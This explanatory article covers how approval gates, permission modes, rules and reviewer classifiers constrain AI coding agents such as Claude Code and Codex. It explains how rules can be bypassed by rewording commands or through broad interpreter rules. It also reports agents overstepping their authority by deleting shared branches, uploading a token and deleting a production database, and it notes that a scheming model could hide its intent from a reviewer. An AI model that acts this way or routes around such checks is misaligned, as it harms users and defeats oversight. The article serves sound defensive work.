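# When an approval gate actually constrains an AI agent: user settings, reviewers and the surrounding system

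## What an approval gate is and what it needs in order to work

An AI agent consists of a language model, which chooses actions, and a program that carries them out. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit files, run shell commands and contact outside services, often on a developer's own machine. Some of those actions destroy work or send private data to the wrong place, so most products put an approval gate in front of them. Before a proposed action runs, the gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a reviewer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found approval at runtime in 15.

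An approval gate does not guarantee protection. It can block only the actions that reach it, and blocking an action helps only if the agent does not then get the same result another way.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request. The program adds instructions and a list of available tools to what the user typed, and sends it all to the model as a prompt. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a shell command. If it is a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can involve hundreds of tool calls for a single request, and it ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call.

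In an example session in Anthropic's developer documentation, the user writes one sentence asking for a fix to the failing tests in one file, and the model chooses all the commands. It runs the tests in the shell, and three fail. It then reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. Its next response contains only text, so the loop ends.

The harness is the program around the model. Anthropic's glossary puts it this way: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." A tool call is only text until the harness acts on it, so a check can be placed between the request and the execution. In its guide to permissions, Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions in the prompt influence what the model tries to do, but they don't change what the harness will execute. Typing "Never delete a branch" into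 the conversation makes the model less likely to propose deleting one, but the instruction works as a gate only if a reviewer also reads the conversation and treats the sentence as grounds for refusal.

### Allow, ask and deny

A gate can handle a tool call in three ways. If it allows the call, the harness executes it immediately, without prompting anyone. If it denies the call, the harness does not execute it and sends the model a refusal. If it requires approval, the harness holds the call until a reviewer answers.

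In Claude Code, users can write deny, ask and allow rules, which the harness checks in that order. It applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode, a session-wide setting for which kinds of action need approval. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a simpler arrangement called an "Approval Gate". Deny rules take absolute priority, allow rules permit low-risk actions, and a human reviews the rest. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a wrong one would do. Their pattern describes the purpose of a gate reasonably well, but in real products the permission mode decides what happens to the remaining actions, and it may let them run without approval.

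An "ask" setting also doesn't determine who answers. The answer may come from the user or from an automated reviewer, a model that approves or refuses in the user's place. OpenAI documents a Codex setting that sends eligible prompts either to the user, which is the default, or to a reviewer agent. Ordinary code can also answer. Anthropic explains that developers who build on Claude Code can attach a hook, a script that runs before a tool call and can deny it, and can supply a function that answers the calls nothing else has decided. An unattended run may have no reviewer at all, and the cautious choice is then to deny the call. Current versions of Claude Code do this by default, according to Anthropic's page on permission modes, unless the developer has chosen another mode or arranged for something to approve the call.

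Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Rules still apply, and a person resumes reviewing after repeated blocks, but a model is now the only reviewer for many calls. Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe, but that claim is now out of date.

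### Why an agent proposes something harmful

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeager action. The agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes beyond what the user authorised. It uses a credential it came across, say, or deletes something that was in the way.
- Honest mistake. The agent misjudges how far an action reaches. It takes a shared resource for a test resource, or someone else's branch for its own.
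- Prompt injection. Someone has planted instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and they turn the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
- Misaligned model. The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, which is a developer's judgement of its own models.

Anthropic also keeps an internal log of incidents. Entries include an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted migrations against a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness.

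Its answer to all four is to block the action. That is reasonable, since a gate can refuse a deletion without establishing a motive, but the cause affects how well the gate works. An overeager step is hard for a reviewer to spot because it looks like sensible problem-solving carried a little too far. An agent that has made an honest mistake may drop the plan if the refusal includes an explanation of the error, while one under an attacker's instructions has reason to keep trying. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, concede that OpenAI's automated reviewer is no defence against a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could write a request that looks benign, or do harm where the reviewer never sees it.

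Ordinary, well-meaning work also puts some pressure on an approval gate. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which pushes it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. They give this as a reason for leaving the decision to a separate agent.

### One request under three setups

The branch incident shows how much depends on the setup. In Git, the version-control system most programmers use, a branch is a separate line of work. Branches can exist on a developer's machine and on the remote, the server copy that the whole team shares. Deleting a local branch usually affects only one person, but deleting a remote branch removes it for everybody and may destroy the only copy of a colleague's work.

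In a case Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the ones it took to be old, and issued a delete command. Listing branches is harmless, and Claude Code runs read-only Git commands without a permission prompt. The delete is the proposal that matters. Suppose none of the user's rules match it.

In Manual mode, the harness shows the user the command and waits for approval. The gate works only if the user notices that the command acts on the remote.

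In auto mode, the harness sends the command to the classifier, which reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's commentary. Anthropic says auto mode would block this command because the request was vague, the action is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. The agent gets a refusal, and the user doesn't have to do anything.

In bypass mode, the agent acts without approval prompts, so the harness runs the command and deletes the branches before anyone has read the command.

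The model, the request and the command are identical each time. A deny rule that matched the command would block it in all three modes, because Claude Code applies deny rules even in bypass mode. Git deletes remote branches through its push command, so a rule against pushes would block the deletion in the form an agent would usually write it. But Anthropic warns that these rules match the text of a command, so the same operation written differently can get past them.

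Auto mode's refusal is also less certain than the description suggests, because the classifier has to judge what the user meant. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 128 prompts for this kind of request, in which the intent is clear but the target, reach or risk of the action is not. Wang and colleagues argue that some of this ambiguity can't be removed, because only the user knows the missing fact and no model can recover it from the prompt.

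A reviewer that doesn't know what the user meant can still refuse an action. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch delete, whichever branches the user had in mind. A user who did mean to include the remote then has to say so. Manual mode has an advantage here as long as users read the prompts, because the person answering already knows what they meant.

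### The conditions as a chain

For a gate to stop a harmful action, several things have to go right in sequence. The action has to reach the gate. Then either a rule denies it, or the gate asks and the reviewer refuses. Then the denial has to hold, meaning that the agent does not bring about the same harm by another route. As a formula:

P(stopped) = r × (n + q × d) × h

| Term | The chance that | Counted among |
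|---|---|---|
| r | the action reaches the gate | all harmful actions the agent attempts |
| n | a rule denies it | actions that reach the gate |
| q | the gate asks a reviewer | actions that reach the gate |
| d | the reviewer refuses | actions on which the gate asks |
| h | the denial holds | actions that a rule or a reviewer denied |

Each term is conditional on the steps before it, so the right-hand column matters. The terms n and q are shares of the actions that reach the gate, and the remainder, 1 − n − q, is the share the gate allows without asking anyone. If h differs between a rule's denial and a reviewer's, the formula uses the average over the two.

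For the branch deletion in bypass mode, with no deny rule, n and q are both zero, so the product is zero however good the reviewer is. OpenAI's *Auto-review* likewise says of Codex that with the approval policy set to "never", "there is nothing to review." In Manual mode, if the harness asks about every such command, q is 1 and the formula reduces to r × d × h. With a deny rule that catches every form of the command, n is 1 and the formula reduces to r × h, which does not depend on the reviewer.

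Those two terms remain in every case, and if either is zero, the other terms make no difference. If r is zero, the harm happens outside the gate's coverage, for instance in another program that the agent started earlier, so neither strict rules nor an attentive reviewer can catch it. If only half of the harmful actions reach the gate, it can stop at most that half.

The other term, h, matters because a refusal usually doesn't stop the agent from continuing. The harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of the tool call, and according to Anthropic, Claude then "typically attempts a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed". Answering No in the main conversation stops the turn unless the user adds a reason, in which case the agent receives the reason and continues. In auto mode, the refusal comes with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around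 the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the harness ends the process at that point according to Anthropic's engineering post, but according to its current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues. An instruction to the model doesn't enforce the refusal, so h also depends on what the agent can still access afterward. OpenAI treats this as a separate layer in Codex, where the sandbox limits what the agent can technically do and the approval policy determines when it must ask.

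Vendors' figures do not translate directly into these terms. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The automated reviewer checked the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. The reviewer's overall denial rate was about 1 percent, but d is the refusal rate on harmful actions alone, and nearly all of the 720 were presumably harmless. Only a test with known dangerous actions can show whether a reviewer that approves 99 percent of ordinary traffic is excellent or useless.

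The terms also affect each other. Sending more actions to a person raises q, but Huang and Zhou note that too many prompts lead users to approve by reflex, which lowers d. P(stopped) also doesn't measure how much harmless work a gate blocks. A gate that denied everything would score very well on the formula, but its users would switch it off. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustration with the restrictions pushes Codex users into Full Access mode, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything.

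## How settings decide which actions need approval

Once an action reaches the gate, settings determine whether it runs, fails or goes to a reviewer. In the formula above, they largely set n, the share of actions that a rule denies, and q, the share for which the gate requests approval. In Manual mode, whether Claude Code requires approval depends on the kind of action. Reading a file doesn't require approval, but editing one or running most commands does. Codex runs the agent's commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system and requests approval mainly when a command needs something outside it. Vendors change these defaults often, so each one below is dated.

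### Claude Code's permission modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed six modes in September 2026:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads | The user answers a prompt |
| Accept edits | Reads, plus edits and common file commands in the working directory | The user answers a prompt |
| Plan | Reads, plus commands the classifier approves if auto mode is available | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
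| Auto | Reads and most edits in the working directory | The classifier decides |
| Don't ask | Reads and anything the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | A few exceptions still prompt |

Some of the names are misleading. Accept edits mode also lets the agent delete and move files in the working directory, because Anthropic counts `rm` and `mv` among the common file commands. Don't ask mode refuses calls that would bring up a prompt in Manual mode, whereas bypass mode, which sounds similar, allows them. Don't ask mode therefore suits an automated job that nobody is watching.

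The mode is only a baseline, and Claude Code also keeps a list of protected paths, which includes Git's internal folder, the start-up files of the user's shell and Claude Code's own configuration. An agent that could edit these freely could change what runs later or loosen its own rules. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before writing to a protected path, and in auto mode the classifier usually reviews the write. A saved allow rule doesn't approve the write in advance, but bypass mode lets it through.

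Even bypass mode keeps a few prompts, mainly for commands that would delete the home directory, the root of the filesystem or something similarly important. In a terminal session in auto or bypass mode, Claude Code denies the command if nobody answers this prompt within two minutes. Since version 2.1.311, users can turn this prompt off in bypass mode. The check covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, and Anthropic warns that it can miss some commands, so it doesn't replace a sandbox.

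Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan, but Claude Code doesn't enforce that block if the user started an interactive terminal session with bypass mode available. The model is still told to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts runs without a prompt.

### Deny, ask and allow rules

Rules apply in addition to the mode, and Claude Code checks them in the order deny, ask, allow. For example, a user might have three rules for Git: deny `git push *`, ask `git clean *` and allow `git *`. The asterisk stands for any text.

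- `git log` matches only the allow rule, so it runs.
- `git clean -f` matches both the ask rule and the allow rule, so the user gets a prompt.
- `git push origin main` matches both the deny rule and the allow rule, so Claude Code refuses it.
- `git log && git push origin main` joins two commands, and Claude Code refuses the whole line because one part matches a deny rule.

Allow rules work the opposite way for joined commands, which run without a prompt only if every part is approved. An allow rule for a harmless command therefore doesn't cover other commands the agent attaches to it.

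A deny rule that names a whole tool is stronger than one with a pattern. If the rule is just `Bash`, the name of Claude Code's tool for running shell commands, the harness removes the tool from the model's context, so the model can't propose using it. If the rule has a pattern, the tool remains and Claude Code blocks each matching call.

Deny rules apply in every mode. Ask rules still prompt the user in auto and bypass modes, but in don't-ask mode a matching call fails. Allow rules have no effect in bypass mode, which already allows almost everything. In auto mode, Claude Code first checks for a matching rule, then lets reads and ordinary edits in the working directory run, and sends everything else to the classifier. A command that matches a narrow allow rule therefore runs without review by the classifier or the user.

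Deny rules take priority, with one exception. Users can install add-ons that Anthropic calls mods, and some of these can answer permission checks. Such a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't run on a Team or Enterprise login. Hooks, the scripts that run before a tool call, can't override a deny rule, though they can block calls that the rules allow.

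### When settings files disagree

Settings can come from five levels. In June 2026, Anthropic ranked them in this order, highest first:

1. Managed settings, which an organisation's administrator deploys.
2. Command-line arguments, which last for one session.
3. Local settings, which belong to one person in one repository.
4. Project settings, which the repository contains and everyone working on it shares.
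5. User settings, which follow a person across all projects.

When a setting can hold only one value, the value from the highest level that sets it applies. A project's value therefore overrides the user's own, which may surprise someone who expects their personal file to take precedence.

Permission rules work differently because Claude Code merges the rules from all levels and then applies them in the order deny, ask, allow. If any level denies a command, Claude Code blocks it, even if another level allows it. For example, a project's deny rule overrides a user's allow rule, and the reverse is also true.

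Merging also means that a person's allow rules may be spread over several files. The `/permissions` command lists every active rule and the file it came from, so it is a better guide to what the gate will do than any single file.

### Claude Code's starting mode in 2026

When someone opens a terminal session, Claude Code takes the mode from a command-line flag if there is one, then from the `defaultMode` setting, and otherwise from a built-in default. The built-in default changed twice in 2026:

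| Date | Individual and Team plans | Enterprise plans, API accounts and cloud providers | Unattended runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 14 August | Manual | Manual | Manual |
| From 14 August | Auto | Manual, with auto as an option | Manual |
| By 24 November, with version 2.1.283 or later | Auto | Auto | Manual |

In May, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* described auto mode as a research preview. The August announcement left it optional for Enterprise, API and cloud customers to give administrators time to review the change. Anthropic now says that, from version 2.1.283, auto is the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, except for organisations with its configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, which still start in Manual mode.

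As an exception to the row for unattended runs, some of these runs could start in auto mode before version 2.1.302 if they didn't fetch Anthropic's feature flags, for example because the user had turned telemetry off. Older installations may also have an older default. A user who has already chosen a different mode normally keeps it, although Claude Code may ask once whether to switch.

In September 2026, "Claude Code with default settings" could describe two quite different gates, depending on the customer's plan. A test result or incident report is hard to interpret if it gives neither the version nor the mode.

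### How one click becomes a rule

Suppose the agent proposes `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. In Manual mode, the user can refuse the command, approve it once, approve it and save a rule for `npm test *`, or approve it and switch the session to auto mode.

Choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command saves the rule, which also covers later commands that begin with the words before the asterisk and continue differently. Claude Code saves the rule in a local settings file, usually at the root of the repository, and applies it to future sessions anywhere in that repository, with no expiry date. The same kind of approval for file edits ends with the session.

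If the agent joined commands together, a single click makes Claude Code save one rule for each part that needed approval, up to five.

Claude Code offers lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything that approval would allow. When it saves a file path in a rule, it escapes special characters so that the rule matches only that path. But these safeguards apply to the wording of a rule, and a command's effect can change while its wording stays the same. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project currently defines under that name, so if the agent edits the script, the old approval covers the new version.

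### Why an allow rule for Python covers almost everything

Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. A rule that allows `python *` fixes only the first word of the command, so the rest could be the name of a script that the agent wrote a minute earlier.

That script can delete files, contact other machines and start other programs. Claude Code checks the command's text against its rules but doesn't analyze what the script will do. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's deny rules for particular files also don't apply to a Python or Node script that opens files itself. Unless a sandbox restricts it, the agent can use Python to do nearly anything the user's account can do. In its August announcement, Anthropic called allow rules of this kind "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any shell command, and found that a large share of users had them.

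Programs that launch other programs cause the same problem. An allow rule for `docker exec *` or `npx *` approves whatever comes after those words. Anthropic recommends writing a separate rule for each combination of launcher and inner command. The position of the asterisk also affects how much a rule allows. `git log *` allows only one Git operation, but `git * main` allows any operation if the command ends in `main`. Claude Code now warns about rules like the second at startup.

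Auto mode sets aside the broadest allow rules, including those for interpreters, because they would let commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules such as `npm test` stay in effect. When the user leaves auto mode, Claude Code restores the broad rules. A user who switches to Manual mode to be more careful can therefore end up with less protection, because a restored allow rule lets the agent run Python commands without the review that the classifier gave them in auto mode.

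### Codex: when it asks, what it can do and who answers

Codex divides the decision among three settings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described them as follows in June 2026.

`approval_policy` determines when Codex asks for approval. Under `untrusted`, only reads that Codex classifies as safe run automatically. Under `on-request`, Codex asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. Under `never`, it doesn't ask at all. A granular version lets the user keep some categories of prompt and reject others automatically.

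`sandbox_mode` determines what commands can do. The `read-only` setting permits no changes. With `workspace-write`, the agent can edit files in the current folder and temporary folders, but it has no network access unless the user turns it on. `danger-full-access` removes the sandbox.

`approvals_reviewer` determines who answers: `user`, the default, or `auto_review` for the reviewer agent.

The branch deletion from the previous section shows how they combine. Suppose Codex proposes `git push origin --delete old-login`, which deletes a branch on the team's server and therefore needs the network. The outcomes below follow from OpenAI's description of each setting:

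| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Reviewer | What happens to the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | User | The user gets a prompt |
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Automated | The reviewer agent decides |
| `workspace-write` | `untrusted` | User | The user gets a prompt |
| `read-only` | `on-request` | User | The user gets a prompt |
| `workspace-write` | `never` | None | It fails, because the sandbox has no network |
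| `read-only` | `never` | None | It fails, because the sandbox has no network |
| `danger-full-access` | `never` | None | It runs |

The first row is the preset that OpenAI recommended for folders under version control in June 2026. For other folders it recommended `read-only`.

The policy `never` appears in both the most and the least restrictive rows of the table, so you can't tell from it alone how much the agent can do. Changing the reviewer doesn't widen the sandbox or send more actions to review. The reviewer agent receives only requests that would otherwise have gone to the user.

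Widening the sandbox changes which actions reach the reviewer. If the user turns on network access in `workspace-write`, deleting a branch on a server no longer requires access outside the sandbox, so under `on-request` Codex has no obvious reason to ask for approval. A developer who turned on the network to download packages may not expect that. Codex keeps the local `.git` folder read-only by default, but that doesn't protect branches on a server.

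Codex applies a different test to calls to outside apps. OpenAI says it always requires approval for a call if the tool's developer has labelled it as destructive, so this safeguard depends on the developer labelling it correctly.

### What a repository can impose

A repository can contain its own settings, and everyone who downloads a copy gets them. This is convenient for a team, but people also open repositories written by strangers.

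Claude Code applies a project's deny and ask rules immediately. It applies the project's allow rules, and gives the agent access to any extra folders in the project's settings, only after the user has seen them listed in a dialog and confirmed that they trust the project folder. The local settings file normally doesn't need this confirmation because it belongs to the user. If Git tracks the file, though, Claude Code treats it as part of the repository and holds back its allow rules too.

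A repository's settings can't start a session in bypass mode or turn on auto mode. In June 2026, Anthropic also said that Claude Code does not read custom instructions for the classifier from shared project settings. But a repository's settings can select any other mode for terminal sessions, and they override the user's choice. For example, they could start a session in accept edits mode for someone who prefers Manual.

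If a project's settings file selects auto mode, Claude Code ignores that selection but then uses the built-in default instead of the user's own setting. Since the built-in default is now auto on most accounts, a user who chose Manual mode could apparently end up in auto mode. A command-line flag avoids this because it takes precedence over the other settings.

Claude Code never shows the trust dialog in unattended runs. It skips an untrusted repository's allow rules in these runs, but other project settings can still take effect. Anthropic advises users to decide what such a repository may run before they start, and suggests, among other measures, disabling hooks on the command line. Disabling them in the user's own settings isn't enough, because the project's settings can re-enable them.

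Depending on the setup, a Codex session may start in `read-only` until the user trusts the folder. Codex also makes a project's `.codex` folder read-only by default, even where the agent can edit everything around it.

### What administrators can lock

Managed settings let an organisation fix part of the approval gate for all its users. A sample file from Anthropic blocks the agent from reading files that usually contain passwords and keys, disables bypass mode, and makes Claude Code ignore permission rules set at any other level. Under that last setting, clicking "don't ask again" can no longer exempt actions from approval, because Claude Code ignores the rules in the user's files.

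If an administrator makes Manual the default starting mode, people can still switch to auto mode during a session. Preventing that requires a separate setting that turns auto mode off.

Whether a policy applies also depends on how it reaches the machine. An organisation can deliver managed settings from Anthropic's or its own servers, through device-management software or in a file on each machine. By default, according to Anthropic, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain. For example, a security team might put deny rules in a file on every laptop, and a colleague might later use the admin console, which ranks higher, to choose a default model. The deny rules would then stop applying on laptops that receive the console's settings. Claude Code would show no warning, although the `/status` command lists the skipped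 source. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can tell Claude Code to merge the sources.

A session in Anthropic's cloud doesn't read a policy file stored on the developer's laptop, so an organisation that wants the same restrictions there has to deliver them from the server.

Codex administrators can restrict which reviewers users may choose. They can also replace part of the policy that the reviewer agent applies, and their version takes precedence over a user's. OpenAI calls these controls managed requirements, and they can also cover network access.

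### Defaults in six coding agents

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the default settings of six coding agents. The comparison is background for the paper's own system, YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The middle columns below cover the agents' built-in tools for reading and editing files. Shell commands go through a separate filter, which checks the text of each command against a list of rules.

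| Agent | Edits inside the project | Files outside the project | Default shell rules | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks to read, denies writing | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Denies | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with fallback |
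| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Denies | 122 | Optional |

"With fallback" means that when a command fails in the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again without one.

The same edit to a project file would trigger an approval prompt in three of these products and go through without one in the other three. The products differ more on files outside the project, where Gemini CLI's file tools refuse access and Cursor's allow it without asking. The number of shell rules is a poor measure of strictness, because rewording a command can get it past them.

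The entry for Claude Code describes Manual mode, which is no longer the usual default. In auto mode, most edits inside the project run without a prompt. As of November 2026, the first attempt to read a file outside the project with the built-in tools prompts the user, whose answer can also apply to later reads. The classifier generally reviews writes outside the project.

The Codex entry seems to conflict with OpenAI's documentation, which says Codex asks before editing files outside the workspace. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, they told Codex to change a file one folder above the project, and it proposed a shell command and asked the user to approve it. The apparent conflict may arise because the editing tool blocks such changes, while the shell lets Codex request them. The other four entries predate the paper's publication in September 2026, and those vendors may have changed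 their defaults since.

### What triggers a prompt, and what the user can answer

Besides approval prompts, the survey by Wang and colleagues found two other common controls. As of April 2026, 16 of the 21 systems let users set boundaries such as permitted folders or network ranges, and 14 let users write policies. None asked users to label which data they trusted, and none used intent anchoring, the survey's term for having a model check each action against the user's original request.

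The controls differ in how much work they give the user. Runtime approval offers a strong guarantee in principle, since each sensitive action waits for consent, but it demands the most attention. In an example from Wang and colleagues, asking Claude Code to "refactor the authentication module" could trigger dozens of prompts, because every file write, shell command and call to an outside service may need approval. This example describes Manual mode. In Codex's usual preset, the edits and many of the commands would stay inside the sandbox, and prompts would appear mainly when the agent needed network access or a file outside the sandbox.

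Written policies vary in what enforces them. The harness can check a rule in a settings file. Many products also let users write instructions in ordinary language, such as in Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md` file, but Wang and colleagues object that this asks the model to enforce them on itself. That was a fair description of most systems in April, but it is less accurate for Claude Code in auto mode, where a separate classifier also reads the file.

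Products have tried to make prompts less tiring by offering more choices than yes and no. In Claude Code, the user can attach a comment to an approval or a refusal. The most common shortcut is some form of "always allow". Wang and colleagues criticise it because each click quietly expands what the agent may do, and they found no system with a principled way to narrow those permissions again. They attribute the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to overly broad permissions, which gave the agent write access to production resources during a development task.

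One of Claude Code's newer prompts lets the user block more actions. When the agent first tries to read outside the working directory in auto mode, the user can block such reads in every mode and every later session. The ordinary prompt for a shell command has no equivalent option. The user can permanently allow a family of commands with one click, but refusing applies only to the command shown. To block the whole family, the user must write a deny rule by hand.

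## How people set their gates, and why settings loosen

How much an approval gate protects someone depends on the settings they choose and on how those settings change over months of use. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can see how people use their products. Both found many users removing approval prompts, and OpenAI found this among its own staff.

### What Claude Code users had configured by June 2026

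In its August announcement, Anthropic gave these figures for June:

| Setting | Share | Counted among |
|---|---|---|
| Had written a shell allow rule by hand | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
| Had a rule that allows any shell command | 5% | Unclear |
| Had a rule for an interpreter such as Python or Node | Another 43% | Unclear |
| Had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users |
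| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

Anthropic's wording leaves open whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, 48% had a rule that lets the agent run almost any code, and only 1.5% had written only narrow shell rules. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about 24% of all users had such a broad rule. The lower figure seems more plausible, since narrow rules for things like running tests are useful and easy to write. Even at that figure, Manual mode would let a Python script run without asking for about one user in four.

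The 62% includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" on `npm test` and people who work in bypass mode all day, so it doesn't show how many people had a weak gate.

The last row counts sessions, so it is a poor measure of how many people use bypass mode. Suppose one of ten Claude Code users starts three sessions in bypass mode, and the other nine start one session each in Manual. Three of the twelve sessions, or 25%, start in bypass mode, but only 10% of the people use it. The share of people could also be well above 25% if many of them use bypass mode only occasionally.

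Anthropic adds that the share, apparently of users with a handwritten rule, was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. It doesn't say how much of the growth came from existing users and how much from new ones. The figures also date from before auto mode became the default. Auto mode sets the broadest rules aside, so those rules now matter mainly to people who work in Manual mode or return to it. Anthropic published the numbers to argue for auto mode, so it had a reason to pick ones that make manual approval look weak.

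### How friction weakens the gate

OpenAI found similar habits in its own offices. Trębacz and colleagues list three ways in which the friction of approval makes Codex less secure:

- Users switch to Full Access mode, which leaves only the model's own training to prevent harm.
- Users write allow rules that are too broad. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file even let the agent start a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off.
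- Users approve commands that they don't fully understand, because they lack the expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

Full Access mode and broad rules reduce q, the share of actions that the gate sends to a reviewer. Careless approval reduces d, the chance that the reviewer refuses a harmful action. An administrator who inspects settings files can find the broad rules but not the careless approvals. In Codex, commands that match a broad rule run without a prompt and outside the sandbox.

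OpenAI doesn't say how large the sizable minority was. These users work at a company that builds coding agents, so most of them probably weren't ignorant of the risk. The burden of the prompts is a better explanation. Trębacz and colleagues say that the actions awaiting approval are often mundane network calls or simple Python scripts, and that the wait often makes long background sessions impossible. In their snapshot, the automated reviewer refused only about 1% of the requests that would otherwise have interrupted the user. If the reviewer was right, a person would have answered about a hundred prompts for each one worth refusing. Anthropic says Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool, so even a low rate of prompts can mean many interruptions.

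### The loop by which settings loosen

Suppose a developer asks an agent in Manual mode to find out why a data import keeps failing.

1. The agent writes a short Python script to look at the file. The harness asks for approval, so the developer stops what they were doing, reads the script and approves it. If the developer is away from the desk, the agent waits.
2. The agent needs another script, slightly different from the last. The earlier approval doesn't cover it, and a narrow rule wouldn't either, because it would match only the command it was written for.
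3. After a few dozen of these, all harmless, the developer writes an allow rule for `python *`. The prompts stop and the work speeds up immediately.
4. Weeks later, the agent decides that some records in a shared database are causing an error, and writes a script to delete them. That command also begins with `python`, so the harness runs it without asking.

The rule can't save time and still stop the deletion, because it checks only the start of a command, and the two commands start the same way. The developer had seen dozens of Python prompts, all harmless, and concluded that such prompts were safe.

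The developer also has little reason to tighten the rule later. Deleting it would immediately bring back prompts that take time every day, while a broad rule may go months without causing visible harm.

The safer ways to avoid prompts usually take more work. In its March post on auto mode, Anthropic describes two options users had at the time: a sandbox, which is safe but needs configuring for each new capability, and bypass mode, which takes a single flag. Busy users are likely to choose bypass mode. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether.

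A sandbox reduces the pressure to loosen settings but doesn't remove it. Most actions in OpenAI's snapshot would never have caused a prompt, yet some OpenAI staff still found the remaining prompts annoying enough to write broad rules.

None of these sources tracks individual users from their first approval prompts to a broad rule and then to an accident, so the full loop is inferred from its parts. Some users may instead copy a colleague's settings file. Their gates end up just as loose, but showing fewer prompts would do less to prevent that.

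### How settings change with experience

The best evidence on change over time is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval (full auto-approval) in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

The study also counted how often users interrupted Claude during a turn, which lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

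Anthropic suggests that this reflects a steady accumulation of trust, and partly that Claude Code started in Manual mode at the time and users needed time to set it up the way they liked. The heaviest users may also have preferred auto-approval from the beginning. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had to average about five a day.

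### Whether oversight is lost or moves to monitoring

Anthropic infers that experienced users supervise differently. A new user who approves each action has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. On this view, people can oversee an agent well without approving every step, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Anthropic also counts Claude's own questions as oversight, since on complex tasks Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. But these questions help only when the agent recognises that it should ask, and an overeager agent may not doubt the step it is taking.

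The other interpretation is that people have mostly stopped checking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. When users do interrupt, their reasons don't clearly concern safety either. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have stopped something dangerous, but Anthropic's list of common reasons has no separate entry for that. Claude classified the interruptions.

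The rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% may reflect longer turns rather than closer attention. Auto-approval removes the pauses for permission, so a turn can contain more work before it ends. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting one turn, the same level of attention gives nearly a 10% chance over a turn twice as long. Anthropic reports that the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but that figure pools all users and doesn't show whether experienced users had longer turns.

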